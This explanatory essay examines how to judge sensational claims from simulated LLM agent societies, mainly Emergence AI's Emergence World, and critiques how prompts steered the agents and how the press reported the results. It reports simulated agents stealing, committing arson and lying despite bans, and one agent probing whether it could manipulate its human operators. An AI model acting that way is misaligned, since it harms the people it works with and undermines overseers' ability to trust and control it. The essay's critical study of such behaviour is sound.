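# How to judge sensational claims from simulated AI agent societies

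## What is a simulated AI agent society, and what kinds of claim are made from one?

A simulated AI agent society is a group of computer programs, called agents, that share a virtual environment, usually a small town or a game world, and affect one another over many turns. Each agent uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose its actions. On each turn, the agent reads a description of its situation, acts and sees the result. Social scientists build agent societies to study cooperation, rumour or polarisation without recruiting people, and AI companies build them to see how models behave in a group. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a systematic audit, counted 576 such studies in 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

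Simulated societies are older than language models. In classical agent-based modelling, the modeller writes every rule by hand. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) gives the example of an economic agent that buys a resource once its price and the agent's need reach set levels. If a crowd of such agents produces a market crash, anyone can read the rules that produced it. An LLM agent has no such rules. Its behaviour comes from patterns the model learned from a huge amount of human writing and from the experimenter's instructions. An onlooker cannot easily tell which of the two produced a given behaviour, and most disputes about these experiments start from that difficulty.

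### One turn of one agent

A language model on its own retains nothing between calls. *Beyond Static Responses* (Haase and Pokutta, 2025) arranges LLM systems on six levels, from a bare model that answers one prompt at a time, through agents with memory and tools, up to large populations of agents whose interaction produces norms. Every level above the bottom one depends on ordinary software that stores text and feeds it back to the model.

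*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a report on a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI, includes the whole prompt template, so the steps in an agent's turn are easy to follow. At the start of a turn, the software assembles the system prompt, the standing text that sets out who the agent is, what it needs and what it may do. Some blocks are the same for every agent. The software fills the others from a database: the time and weather, who is where, the agent's role and personality, its relationships, its stored memories, its balance of credits, and four needs scored from 0 to 100. Beside the energy score is a warning that the agent will die if the score reaches zero.

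The model responds with a tool call, which is a command such as "go to place" or "vote on proposal". Speech is also a tool call. The software discards the model's closing text, so an agent cannot act merely by describing an action. Before carrying out a command, the software checks that its conditions are met. For example, voting works only at the town hall, so an agent at home cannot vote, whatever the model writes. If the command passes, the software logs the event in memory and updates the world state, the database's record of where everyone is and what everyone owns. The model then receives the result and issues another command, and this repeats until it issues the command that ends the turn.

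The software then builds the next agent's prompt from the changed database. If the first agent stole credits from the second, the second agent's prompt shows a lower balance, and its model generates an action based on that prompt.

A run is one complete simulation. Two runs with identical settings rarely match, because the model chooses its words partly at random, and one different word early on can affect every agent that reads it. The random seed is the number that starts the random draw, and researchers change it to get fresh runs. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran each condition of their experiments thirty times with different seeds and counted each run, rather than each agent, as one observation. This is the sound way to count because agents that have read one another's messages are not independent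 cases. "Seed" can also mean an idea that the experimenter plants in an agent's starting memory.

Emergent behaviour is a group pattern that arises from interaction and that nobody wrote into the instructions. In an ordinary multi-agent team, a designer assigns the roles and asks how well the team does its task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in an open-ended society, the researcher instead asks what overall structure arises from many local interactions. The distinction is less clear in practice because the experimenter always writes some instructions.

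### Smallville and Project Sid

The experiment that made the genre famous dates from 2023. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents into Smallville, a cartoon town with a café, a college and a pharmacy. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, long since superseded. Each agent began with one paragraph of biography. A full record of an agent's life would not fit into a prompt, so Park and colleagues built a "memory stream", a dated list of everything the agent had perceived, planned or concluded, and a formula that selects which entries the model sees:

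score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance. It multiplies recency by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory. Importance is the model's rating of the event, from 1 for brushing one's teeth to 10 for a break-up. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The software rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1. Two or three times a game day, it also asks the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories and stores those conclusions as new memories.

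Most people remember Smallville for its Valentine's Day party. The researchers set two facts in advance: Isabella, who works at the café, meant to hold the party, and Maria had a crush on Klaus. Over two game days, twelve other agents heard about the party, Maria asked Klaus to come with her, and five of the twelve turned up. Of the seven who didn't, three cited other commitments, and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. The party was emergent in a limited sense, since the researchers scripted the idea of it but not the invitations.

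The main formal test measured believability. A hundred human raters watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of interview answers. One set came from the full system, three from versions with parts of the memory switched off, and one from crowdworkers writing in character. The full system ranked first, well ahead of the crowdworkers. But believable answers can be inaccurate, and Park and colleagues did not compare Smallville with any real town. They also noted in a footnote that phrases about agents "going" somewhere are shorthand and imply no human-like agency. Later researchers still adopted believability as a measure. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which 22 of 35 papers on LLM societies relied chiefly on it.

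In *Project Sid* (2024), the start-up Altera emphasized the scale of its simulations, which were societies of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the block-building game Minecraft. In one experiment, Altera gave 30 agents the same personality and the same goal of creating an efficient village, and they settled into different lines of work. A language model assigned the job titles by reading the agents' stated goals. In another experiment, Altera wrote a 20% tax into a constitution, set up a voting procedure and added three agents that campaigned for or against taxation. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the agents voted to lower the rate, and their payments fell from 20% to 9% of what they carried.

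The religion drew the most attention. In a 500-agent world, Altera made 20 agents priests of Pastafarianism, a parody faith whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and gave them a strong motive to convert others. It counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and any agent that said "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the total could not fall. These results come from a single run; simulations of over 1,000 agents had overloaded the game server. The run is decent evidence that agents will take up a theme that other agents press on them, but no evidence that they invent religions. Altera concedes more broadly that the models cannot show democracy or money arising from nothing, because they learned from human writing.

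Project Sid reached the public through a preprint, a company blog post and news stories. A preprint is a research paper posted before independent experts have reviewed it (Park and colleagues posted theirs in April 2023 and presented the reviewed version that autumn). It normally sets out the methods, which a company can leave out of a blog post and a journalist has little room for. Altera's blog post, *What is Project Sid?*, lists democracy, economy and religion among the subjects but doesn't mention the priests or the number of runs. MIT Technology Review's headline said the characters did human things "all on their own", and its story, as quoted in Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters*, described "no further inputs from their human creators" after an initial nudge. TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* described AI personalities "left mostly on their own".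 Even the preprint's abstract mentions only "religious transmission", and the priests appear only in the body.

Platforms with thousands to millions of agents appeared in 2024 and 2025, according to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026). Stories about agent societies have also become darker. Examples include the crime and collapse in Emergence World and the posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though readers had to question whether people were behind those posts.

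### Claims about AI and claims about people

The same log from a simulated town can be used to support a claim about AI or a claim about human society, and *The PIMMUR Principles* distinguishes the two. The agents themselves are the subject of a claim about AI, but they are stand-ins for people in a claim about human society. The second kind of claim therefore needs evidence that the agents resemble those people, preferably from a comparison with records of what real people did.

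The agents in Smallville were extremely agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for the party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she ended up saying she was interested in English literature. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. The agents' agreeableness is a useful finding about that model, but it would be badly misleading as a finding about small-town life.

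Claims about AI can therefore use a simpler design. *Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (2026) describes one in which researchers hold the scenario fixed, swap the model and look for differences in behaviour. This design doesn't require the agents to resemble people, so a study can fail completely as social science and still contain a real warning about the models.

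### Five kinds of claim

Claims also differ in how much they assert. In Larkhill, a town invented as an example, twenty agents grow and trade food and can also steal it.

| Kind of claim | An example from Larkhill |
|---|---|
| Existence | An agent in Larkhill stole food from a neighbour. |
| Rate | Larkhill has about four thefts per run. |
| Comparison | Larkhill has more thefts when model A drives the agents than when model B does. |
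| Mechanism | Agents in Larkhill steal because they have seen other thieves go unpunished. |
| Forecast | As in Larkhill, AI agents that share a real company's warehouse will steal from one another. |

One run can settle an existence claim, provided that the log is genuine and the act deserves its label. An existence claim therefore needs the least evidence of the five kinds, but it can still matter. If a company says that its model never steals, a single well-documented theft refutes the company's claim, even if it happened in only one run. The company has a stronger objection if the prompt asked for the theft, because the run then shows little more than that the model followed instructions.

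Estimating a rate requires repeated runs. Suppose nine runs of Larkhill produce no thefts and a tenth produces forty. The average is four thefts per run, but no run had four, and a researcher who did only one run would have reported either zero or forty. Having 200 agents in total does not make up much for having few runs, since one theft can set off the next.

A comparison between two models depends on two rates, both of them uncertain. Everything except the model has to stay the same, and the gap has to be large relative to the normal variation between runs. If runs vary as much as those ten did, an average of four thefts for model A and two for model B would be very weak evidence that the models differ.

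Mechanism claims are harder still, because the same pattern can arise in many ways. Zhao and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Zhao and colleagues grade simulations on four levels. A level 0 simulation is a sandbox with no defined target. A level 1 simulation reproduces a defined pattern, such as polarisation on a social network. At level 2, the researchers add a hypothesis that links parts of the simulation to real causes, such as a feed that promotes popular posts. At level 3, they add evidence for that link, for instance by weakening the feed's influence and finding that polarisation drops.

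*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) likewise bases the case for a mechanism on the measured effect of an intervention, and on whether that effect holds across models and wordings. In Larkhill, a researcher could hide thefts from bystanders in half of the runs and see whether stealing declines. Altera did something similar in its tax experiment when it froze the constitution so that votes could no longer change the law, and tax payments stayed level. Four simulations per condition provide only modest evidence, but it is the right kind, and it suggests that the law, rather than the campaigners' talk, changed the payments. Saying that agents did something "all on their own" is also a mechanism claim, because it rules out the prompt as the cause, and footage of the behaviour cannot establish that.

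A forecast is a claim about the world outside the simulation. Ye and colleagues, who sort claims into exploratory, mechanism and policy claims, demand the strictest checks for policy claims because readers may mistake a simulated effect for a reliable prediction. We can sometimes trust a forecast without knowing the mechanism behind it. Zhao and colleagues point out that a barometer helps to predict the weather without causing it. Similarly, a method can earn trust through a long record of checked predictions. A newly built simulated town has no such record, so a forecast from it depends on knowing why the agents acted as they did. If Larkhill's agents steal because their prompt says they will starve, warehouse agents with no such prompt may never steal, but if they steal because nobody checks the stock, the warehouse's owner has reason to worry.

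## What did the Emergence World experiment do, and how was it reported?

Emergence World became the best-known agent society of 2026 largely because it compared crime in towns run with different AI models. Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agent software for businesses, ran five copies of the same simulated town, varied the models controlling the residents, and counted the crimes. One town had no crimes and another had 683. The company announced the results in a blog post on 14 May, and the story had already spread across news sites by the time it released a preprint on 6 June.

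### The design

Each town had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents' ten jobs were the same in every town and included a scientist, a conflict mediator and a resource strategist. As Akkil and colleagues explain in the preprint, every agent started with three credits. Agents lost energy constantly and had to go home and spend credits to restore it. They could earn more credits mainly through a regular contest in which they pitched their achievements and voted on who deserved a grant. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it. Any proposal, including one to remove an agent, took effect once it won 70% approval. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but agents still had commands for stealing, punching and setting fire to buildings.

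In four of the towns, a single model controlled all ten agents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, Claude and GPT-5-mini controlled two agents each, and Grok and Gemini controlled three each. All five towns ran at the same time for 15 days with the same weather, news, roles, rules and starting conditions, so any difference between them should come from the model or from chance. "The model" here means a specific product with its maker's default settings. The Grok version, for example, answers without first reasoning step by step.

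Fifteen days is long for an experiment of this kind (Project Sid's societies ran for about four hours), and the length is a strength. Companies want agents that can work for weeks with little supervision, and an hour-long test can't show how agents will behave after weeks of work.

### What happened in the five towns

| Town | Crimes, according to the blog post | Agents alive at the end | Government |
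|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals; 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 | No new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all died within seven days) | No votes |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 new articles |

The Grok town turned violent almost at once. In a log excerpt in the preprint, one agent punches another at 18:25 on the first day, and the victim hits back within the same minute. By the end of that day, five of the ten agents had broken the rules. The Claude agents spent their first day passing twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public claims be testable. They went on to cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which Akkil and colleagues call a rubber-stamp dynamic. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any crimes, but they did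 too little to keep their energy up.

The experiment is strong evidence that agents can behave this way. The company released the logs, which record agents committing theft and arson although their instructions called both acts criminal, so a written ban does not reliably stop these models. The evidence for differences between models is weaker because the published figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each configuration several times and saw the same broad pattern, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show how much the crime counts varied.

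### Five findings and a list of limitations

In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues present five findings that they believe "challenge several current assumptions in the AI safety community". Below the list, they add that they don't mean the findings as causal claims about the underlying models, though some are hard to read any other way.

They write, for instance, that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but this claim about mechanism rests on three offences by one Claude agent in the mixed town. They also describe a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability, because the Gemini town had the richest social output and the most violence. The preprint doesn't measure how rich in ideas that output was, but it does count public posts. There were 360 in the mixed town, 281 in the Gemini town and 249 in the Claude town, which was the most orderly. The small gap between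 the Gemini and Claude towns is little evidence of a trade-off, and Akkil and colleagues left the trade-off out of the preprint's list of observations.

The blog post also claims that agent societies reach tipping points, after which coordination either emerges fully or collapses at once. But the mixed town lost seven agents and kept a fragile government, a result the post itself describes as intermediate. Akkil and colleagues still warn that monitoring agents and stepping in may be too slow. In the preprint three weeks later, they were much more hopeful about the same experiment, writing that the towns had diverged within the first week, so early warning looked feasible and could guide intervention.

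The remaining two findings are mainly claims that something happened, and they hold up better. Both concern the agent Mira, which voted for its own removal from the town and tested whether its billboard posts could manipulate the human operators. Mira may not have done these things spontaneously, because its assigned role was to run social experiments.

In the preprint's limitations section, Akkil and colleagues repeat that the results come from one representative run per condition, and they ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations. They add two warnings that the blog post lacks. First, they used cheaper model variants to save money, and each company's best model might have behaved differently. This matters a good deal because most people encountered the story as a contest between Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT. Second, their measures of crime, governance and deliberation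 are imperfect proxies.

The preprint is also inconsistent about causes. Its definition of the crime measure says that a high count under identical rules shows a propensity "attributable to the model", but its limitations section rules out that inference.

### 352 crimes or 237?

The blog post puts the number of crimes in the mixed town at 352, but the preprint's table of offences by agent lists 158 violent offences, 24 thefts and 55 arsons, for a total of 237. Akkil and colleagues also use 237 in the text and do not explain the difference of 115.

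The most likely explanation may be that the blog post counted failed attempts, while the preprint's crime measure covers only punches, thefts and arson attacks that succeeded. An appendix lists 56 arsons by an agent called Flora, twice the 28 in the table, which is consistent with this explanation.

Another possibility is that the blog post counted threats as crimes, while the preprint's measure officially excludes them. But the table seems to include at least one threat. It lists three offences for Kade, one of the Claude agents, which the appendix describes as one act of intimidation and two thefts. The figure of 352 doesn't match the count from the company's automated classifier either, which flagged 600 violations in the mixed town before any checking. The two documents may also draw on different runs, although both report seven agent deaths. Counting the commands in the released logs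 could probably settle the question.

The blog post and the preprint also differ about the same town's crime count, which rose steeply and then levelled off. In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues date the levelling-off to the point when seven of the ten agents died. In the preprint, they suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had developed some restraint, and they use the shape of the curve to support their argument that agents adapt to those around them. The deaths are a much simpler explanation. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences, and the other residents voted Mira out of existence. To support the restraint explanation, Akkil and colleagues would need to show that the surviving agents each committed fewer crimes than before.

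Outsiders can find these problems only because Emergence AI released the prompts, the configuration and the logs of the representative runs, including votes and individual commands. Its blog post had already received worldwide coverage, and if the company had published nothing else, nobody could have checked the numbers.

### The remedy and who sells it

Akkil and colleagues end the blog post by arguing that there seems to be no reliable way to constrain agents by training alone, so "formally verified safety architectures" must become a foundation of autonomous AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software cannot break a stated rule.

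Emergence AI sells products of this kind. Its customer page, *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems*, advertises "formally verified, risk-managed agent networks". The company's description of its mission, *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*, presents control of autonomous systems as the defining challenge in computing. Readers of the blog post should know about this commercial interest, although the company may well sell verification because it believes in it. The recommendation still needs evidence of its own.

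The towns provide little evidence for a verified safety layer. The experiment didn't compare agents with and without one, and the Claude town had no crimes under the same rules and software as the others. The preprint's better argument is theoretical. Akkil and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and colleagues (2024) that a suitable prompt can draw out any behaviour that a model has some chance of producing. An instruction not to steal might therefore fail under pressure, whereas a prompt can't override software that blocks the theft.

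That argument holds for some harms. Parts of Emergence World already work this way, such as its town-hall rule for voting, and the designers could have ended arson just as easily by disabling the command. Harms are harder to prevent when they involve commands an agent legitimately needs. Agents in these towns lied using the ordinary speech tools, and a check on whether an agent may speak can't stop it from lying.

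### How the story changed in the press

Much of the coverage appeared before the preprint and relied on the blog post. Angelo (2026) called the results a cautionary tale in Fortune's 28 May article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Desmarais covered them for Euronews in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* was more mocking. The experiment also entered an AI incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, as *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation*. The table shows which qualifications each account included.

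| Account | One run shown per town | No causal claims | Cheaper models | Imperfect measures | Company sells the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Preprint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Angelo | No | No | No | No | No |
| Desmarais | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gizmodo | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| OECD entry | No | No | No | No | No |

The first two qualifications were available to the journalists in the blog post. Angelo and Desmarais both quoted the company's conclusion that agents explore the limits of their environment and sometimes get round their guardrails, but neither mentioned that the figures came from single runs. Gizmodo did the most checking. It pointed out that the company hadn't defined "crime" and that the company itself offered what it recommended.

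Some outlets also introduced errors. Gizmodo reported that 98% of proposals passed in the Claude town, but the figure was the share of votes cast in favour. heise's *Research simulation* described the mixed town as a second round, held because the single-model towns had all failed, but all five towns ran in parallel and the Claude town survived intact. ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) attributed 204 crimes to the Grok town without giving a source, and concluded that all the agents had defied their rules. Kotaku reported "humanity's total extinction", although the town had no humans in it. It also quoted lurid headlines from the Grok town's newspaper, such as one about a theft epidemic, as if Grok had written them. According to the preprint, a separate reporter program wrote every town's newspaper, summarising the day's notable events.

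The most popular episode involved Mira and Flora, two agents that had labelled each other romantic partners and set fire to the town hall, a pier and an office tower. Malwarebytes reported that the Guardian called them an AI Bonnie and Clyde. Malwarebytes also listed "self-deletion" among the Gemini town's 683 crimes, but Mira died in the mixed town, and all ten agents in the Gemini town survived. ThePrint described the death as suicide. It also quoted the Guardian's explanation that other agents, worried about the pair's behaviour, had drafted an "agent removal act", and that removal required a 70% vote. Mira's vote for its own removal is on record, but the episode was at least as much an expulsion as a suicide.

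The disclaimer about causes was the least heeded, partly because the company's own people did not follow it. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence AI, told the Guardian that the agents behaved very differently "based on their underlying model". In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), a feature in a magazine from the Indian university IIT Madras, Akkil described behaviour as cascading: an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and crime spreads in the same way. The magazine used this to explain why Claude agents "stayed honest" on their own but changed when they lived with agents based on other models. Such a cascade is plausible and could be tested using the logs, but the preprint reports no such test. The Claude agents were not honest on their own either, since the preprint's audit confirmed more deception in their town than in any other.

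By September, news coverage was giving a more specific cause for the agents' behavior. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* rightly asked in its headline whether agents would do the same in the real world. But it also reported, as the researchers' view, that the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to evolve distinct personalities. The Grok town is a clear counterexample, because its agents were punching and robbing one another on the first day of the run, within 90 minutes of the first recorded blow.

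The OECD entry goes furthest, classing the experiment as an AI incident on the grounds that arson, assault and theft inside the simulation amount to "real realized harm" to virtual communities and property. No person lost anything, and the property existed only as database entries. The entry's text is machine-generated and labelled as such, with a notice that it should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members. The OECD's monitor has a separate category, hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to harm. That category would have suited Emergence World better, because it would have recorded the warning about autonomous agents without counting a simulated fire as real harm.

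## Were the agents instructed or pushed to behave that way?

When an agent does something startling, its prompt is the first place to look for a cause, since language models often act on suggestions in the text they are given. Emergence World's published prompt suggests much of the behaviour that made the news, including the punching and the romance.

### What the prompt rewarded and what it banned

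Akkil and colleagues gave every agent four needs, including Influence. An agent could refill Influence by getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post or posting on the town billboard. It could also "assert social dominance through physical interactions", which the designers listed as punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt and hug. The next sentence warned that physical violence is criminal, so the model had to resolve a conflict between meeting a need by punching and avoiding a crime. The peaceful routes could also be slower, because a proposal had to win a vote and an automated reviewer rejected thin blog posts, whereas a punch needed only another agent within reach.

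Intimidation isn't physical violence, so an agent that threatened a neighbour broke no rule in this passage. That weakens the case against Kade, the Claude agent that supposedly learned bad habits in the mixed town, because one of its three offences was a threat against Flora, which had burned down Kade's home twice.

The designers presented theft in much the same way. The prompt's section on money lists stealing alongside earning, spending and transferring credits. The entry names the command and warns that stealing is illegal, risky and "not recommended". A single theft took all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and could keep the thief alive.

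The description of the arson command calls it an extreme criminal act, for use "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model can meet that condition by deciding that its character wants revenge. The word "character" also encourages the model to treat the town as fiction.

The designers warned, under the heading "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", that agents lose energy and influence faster if they only talk or watch. They then told agents to use physical interactions, but in this passage they named only hugging, kissing and flirting. This is strong evidence that they pushed agents towards romance, but weak evidence that they pushed them towards violence. Flora and Mira became partners in a simulation where every agent in every town was told to kiss and flirt, and where "romantic partner" was one of 20 labels an agent could give a relationship. The prompt also gives each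 agent a numbered list of traits, so the personalities that Live Science described as evolving over time did not start from nothing.

Readers can also check whether the prompt contains the rules that researchers describe. Euronews (2026) repeated the company's list of five prohibitions, which includes deception and hoarding, but the texts in the preprint's appendix ban only violence, theft and arson. In their section on measurement, Akkil and colleagues class deception among acts that break no explicit rule. They also name the town's constitution as one of the three places where agents encountered the prohibitions, yet none of its five founding articles forbids any of the five acts. One article calls stagnation a breach of the social contract, which is another push towards action.

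A ban on lying may appear in a tool description that the appendix leaves out. If there was no such ban, the agents in the Claude town may have been following the written rules closely and lying where no rule forbade it. They committed none of the acts described as criminal in the published text, but they made 18 confirmed false claims about being out of credits.

### The roles

The designers also wrote a paragraph for each of the ten roles, and the software inserted it word for word into the prompt of the agent with that role. Despite the label, the paragraph for the "conflict mediator" told the agent to do the opposite of making peace. The table lists some of these instructions beside the offences each agent committed in the mixed town.

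| Agent and role | Model | From the role text | Offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, conflict mediator | Gemini | "manufacture productive conflict", using "physical confrontations" among other means | 3 |
| Flora, resource strategist | Gemini | use resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals" | 114 |
| Mira, behaviour analyst | Gemini | run social experiments and "spread strategic information" | 102 |
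| Blackbox, intelligence specialist | Grok | "Take what you can, broker secrets" | 9 |
| Kade, risk researcher | Claude | take the risks that other agents avoid | 3 |
| Lovely, community anchor | Claude | be the city's "memory and conscience" | 0 |

Some agents repeated ideas from their role texts while breaking the law. In the first fight in the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor hit back with the words "punch the complacency out". Anchor's role text describes complacency as the enemy. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor over "stagnant pitches" and tax evasion. Flora was told in its role text to track which agents are stagnating and to push for taxes.

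The role texts also shaped good behaviour. In the Claude town, Flora proposed a tax on inactivity, but Flora's instructions in every town were to propose taxes and to make doing nothing expensive. In the mixed town, Lovely built a brick monument to agents that had died. Akkil and colleagues present the monument as constructive emergence, although Lovely's role was to preserve shared history and create rituals. Anyone who discounts the fights because the designers asked for conflict should discount the tax and the monument too.

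However, the role texts are a poor guide to how much crime each agent committed. Anchor's text most plainly invited physical confrontation, yet Anchor committed 3 offences, compared with 216 for Flora and Mira, which ran on the same model. Flora's text contains no mention of fire. The instructions seem to have supplied themes and motives, while something else, perhaps an escalating feud, determined how far each agent went.

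Mira's experiments on humans are a harder case. In the blog post, Akkil and colleagues write that agents showed an awareness of the simulation's limits that "we did not explicitly program", citing Mira's attempts to manipulate the human operators. This is true in a narrow sense, because Mira's role text mentions experiments on agents but not on people. But the designers did ask Mira to engineer behaviour, and they told every agent that it was an AI and that there were secrets to uncover in Emergence World "and beyond". Experimenting on the operators went only slightly further than those instructions. Still, nobody had written it into them, and a company whose agent began testing ways to manipulate its supervisors would want to know, whatever the agent's job description.

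### The same prompt produced no crimes in the Claude town

A strong counterargument is that every town had the same prompt template and roles. If the prompt were enough to cause violence, the Claude town would have been violent too. The difference also appears in a single role. Akkil and colleagues report that Kade, the risk researcher, committed no offences in 1,826 actions in the Claude town, while 3.6% of Kade's actions in the Grok town were offences.

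The shared part of the prompt therefore cannot explain the difference between the towns. The designers varied only one line, which told each agent which model powered its "brain". An agent could conceivably behave to match its model's public reputation, but this seems unlikely to account for hundreds of crimes. Researchers could test it by swapping the names. The remaining explanations are the models themselves and chance, which is hard to rule out with only one published run per town.

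The temptations can also be defended. Akkil and colleagues explain that they included commands for punching, stealing and arson to create moral dilemmas, and a test of honesty needs something to steal. If the purpose is to learn which models resist temptation, the incentives belong in the design, and they make the Claude town's clean record more impressive. Companies also write careless prompts, so if some models treat a badly worded need as permission to steal from their colleagues, anyone who deploys those models should know.

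The prompt makes the overall level of crime impossible to interpret. The Gemini agents committed 683 crimes, but their instructions presented punching as a way to meet a need. Without that suggestion, they might have committed 600 crimes or none. The published results don't show which is more likely, so they can't support a headline about how criminal AI agents are.

The difference between models also has two possible explanations. Gemini agents may be more inclined to crime than Claude agents, or they may give more weight to an incentive when it conflicts with a ban. If they are more inclined to crime, they would cause trouble even in a workplace where nobody has told them that dominance is rewarding. If they only give more weight to incentives, they might not. The crime rate also depends on more than the model. Under the same prompt, offences made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in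 their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town.

A re-run could separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. The researchers would keep the town, the commands, the scarce credits and the bans, and remove only the encouragement from the prompt. They would describe influence as coming from proposals, blog posts and billboard posts. They would remove stealing from the list of things to do with credits, but leave the command available. They would end the description of arson after calling it a crime. The conflict mediator's role would be to mediate conflicts, and Flora and Blackbox would get similarly neutral roles. The researchers would then test each of the four models in several towns with the original prompt and several with the neutral one. Crimes per living agent per day would be a fairer measure than total crimes, since dead agents can't commit any.

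| Result with the neutral prompt | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Crime almost disappears in every town | The encouragement caused most of the crime, and the models differ in how readily they act on it |
| The Gemini and Grok towns stay about as violent as before | The models behave this way without encouragement, at least when credits are scarce |
| Crime falls, but a large gap between the models remains | The prompt and the model both contribute |

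If crime did fall, the researchers could restore the Influence wording and the combative roles one at a time to see which mattered. The re-run wouldn't need 15 days. By the fourth day, the company's automated classifier, which overcounts, had flagged 315 violations in the Grok town and 131 in the Gemini town, so a large change should show up within a week.

### How often researchers steer their agents

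Loaded instructions are common in this field. For *The PIMMUR Principles*, researchers checked each of the 576 studies in their audit against six criteria, whose initials form the name:

- **Profile:** the agents differ from one another.
- **Interaction:** they respond to what other agents actually do.
- **Memory:** they retain something from one round to the next.
- **Minimal-Control:** the instructions leave the outcome open.
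- **Unawareness:** the models can't tell which experiment they are in.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the results with data about real people.

The auditors preregistered their work by filing a dated public plan before they began the search. They later made five changes, including a new search string and a switch to a different paper database, and they explain each one. None of the changes looks designed to make studies fail. However, the auditors already had a good idea of what they would find, because they had drawn up the criteria from a pilot review of 39 papers, 35 of which broke at least one criterion.

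In the full audit, 91.1% of studies failed at least one criterion, and only 14 studies, or 2.4%, passed all six. These figures sound worse than they are, because it is easy to fail one criterion out of six and not every criterion suits every claim. The auditors say that their criteria do not apply to studies that only examine how a group of machines behaves. Much of Emergence World is that kind of study, but Minimal-Control still matters whenever someone describes the agents' behaviour as spontaneous.

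The Minimal-Control test is useful for reading any prompt. An instruction fails if the simulation would still run without it but the reported behaviour would plausibly disappear. Telling agents to talk to their neighbours is fine in a study of rumours, which can't run otherwise. Telling them to be selfish is fine in a study of how selfish people share resources, but not in a study of whether agents share. In Emergence World, the town would still run without the line about social dominance, and the re-run would show whether the crime would disappear.

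The auditors had six language models apply this test to the published prompts. On average, the models judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents towards the result. Among open-ended agent societies, the category closest to Emergence World, 37.5% passed. That category has only ten studies, and 37.5% is probably three of the eight that gave enough information to judge.

"Roughly half" is a reasonable estimate, but the decimal place in 50.6% means little, because the figure averages judges that disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 passed 28% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 passed 73%. The auditors also compared the models with human verdicts on 33 simulations and found only moderate agreement, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The share of steering prompts may be too high, because the models tended to object when researchers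 gave agents personality traits, which the human judges accepted as ordinary variety. It could instead be too low, because the count excludes studies with missing prompts, and the auditors suspect that researchers who don't report their prompts are more likely to have broken the rule.

### Taking the instruction out

Someone who only reads a prompt can only guess what the agents would have done under a different one, so the auditors re-ran five published experiments with changed designs. They chose studies that had released complete code and that already broke either Minimal-Control or Unawareness. The five therefore show what effects a flawed design can have, but not how common those effects are. Two of the experiments depend mainly on a single instruction.

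Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how fake news spreads. Auditors reproduced the study with 30 agents, two of which started with a false story. In each of 20 rounds, every agent talked to three others, reflected, and decided whether to believe the story. The original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe, and that the agents should do the same. With that instruction, an average of 56% of agents believed the story at the end. When the auditors deleted the instruction, the average fell to 33%.

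The agents' written reasoning helps explain the drop. Agents given the instruction copied it word for word into their reasoning and endorsed the story, while agents without it often asked for independent verification. They were especially hard to fool about science. When the story concerned hurricanes at the equator, for example, they used basic geography to reject it.

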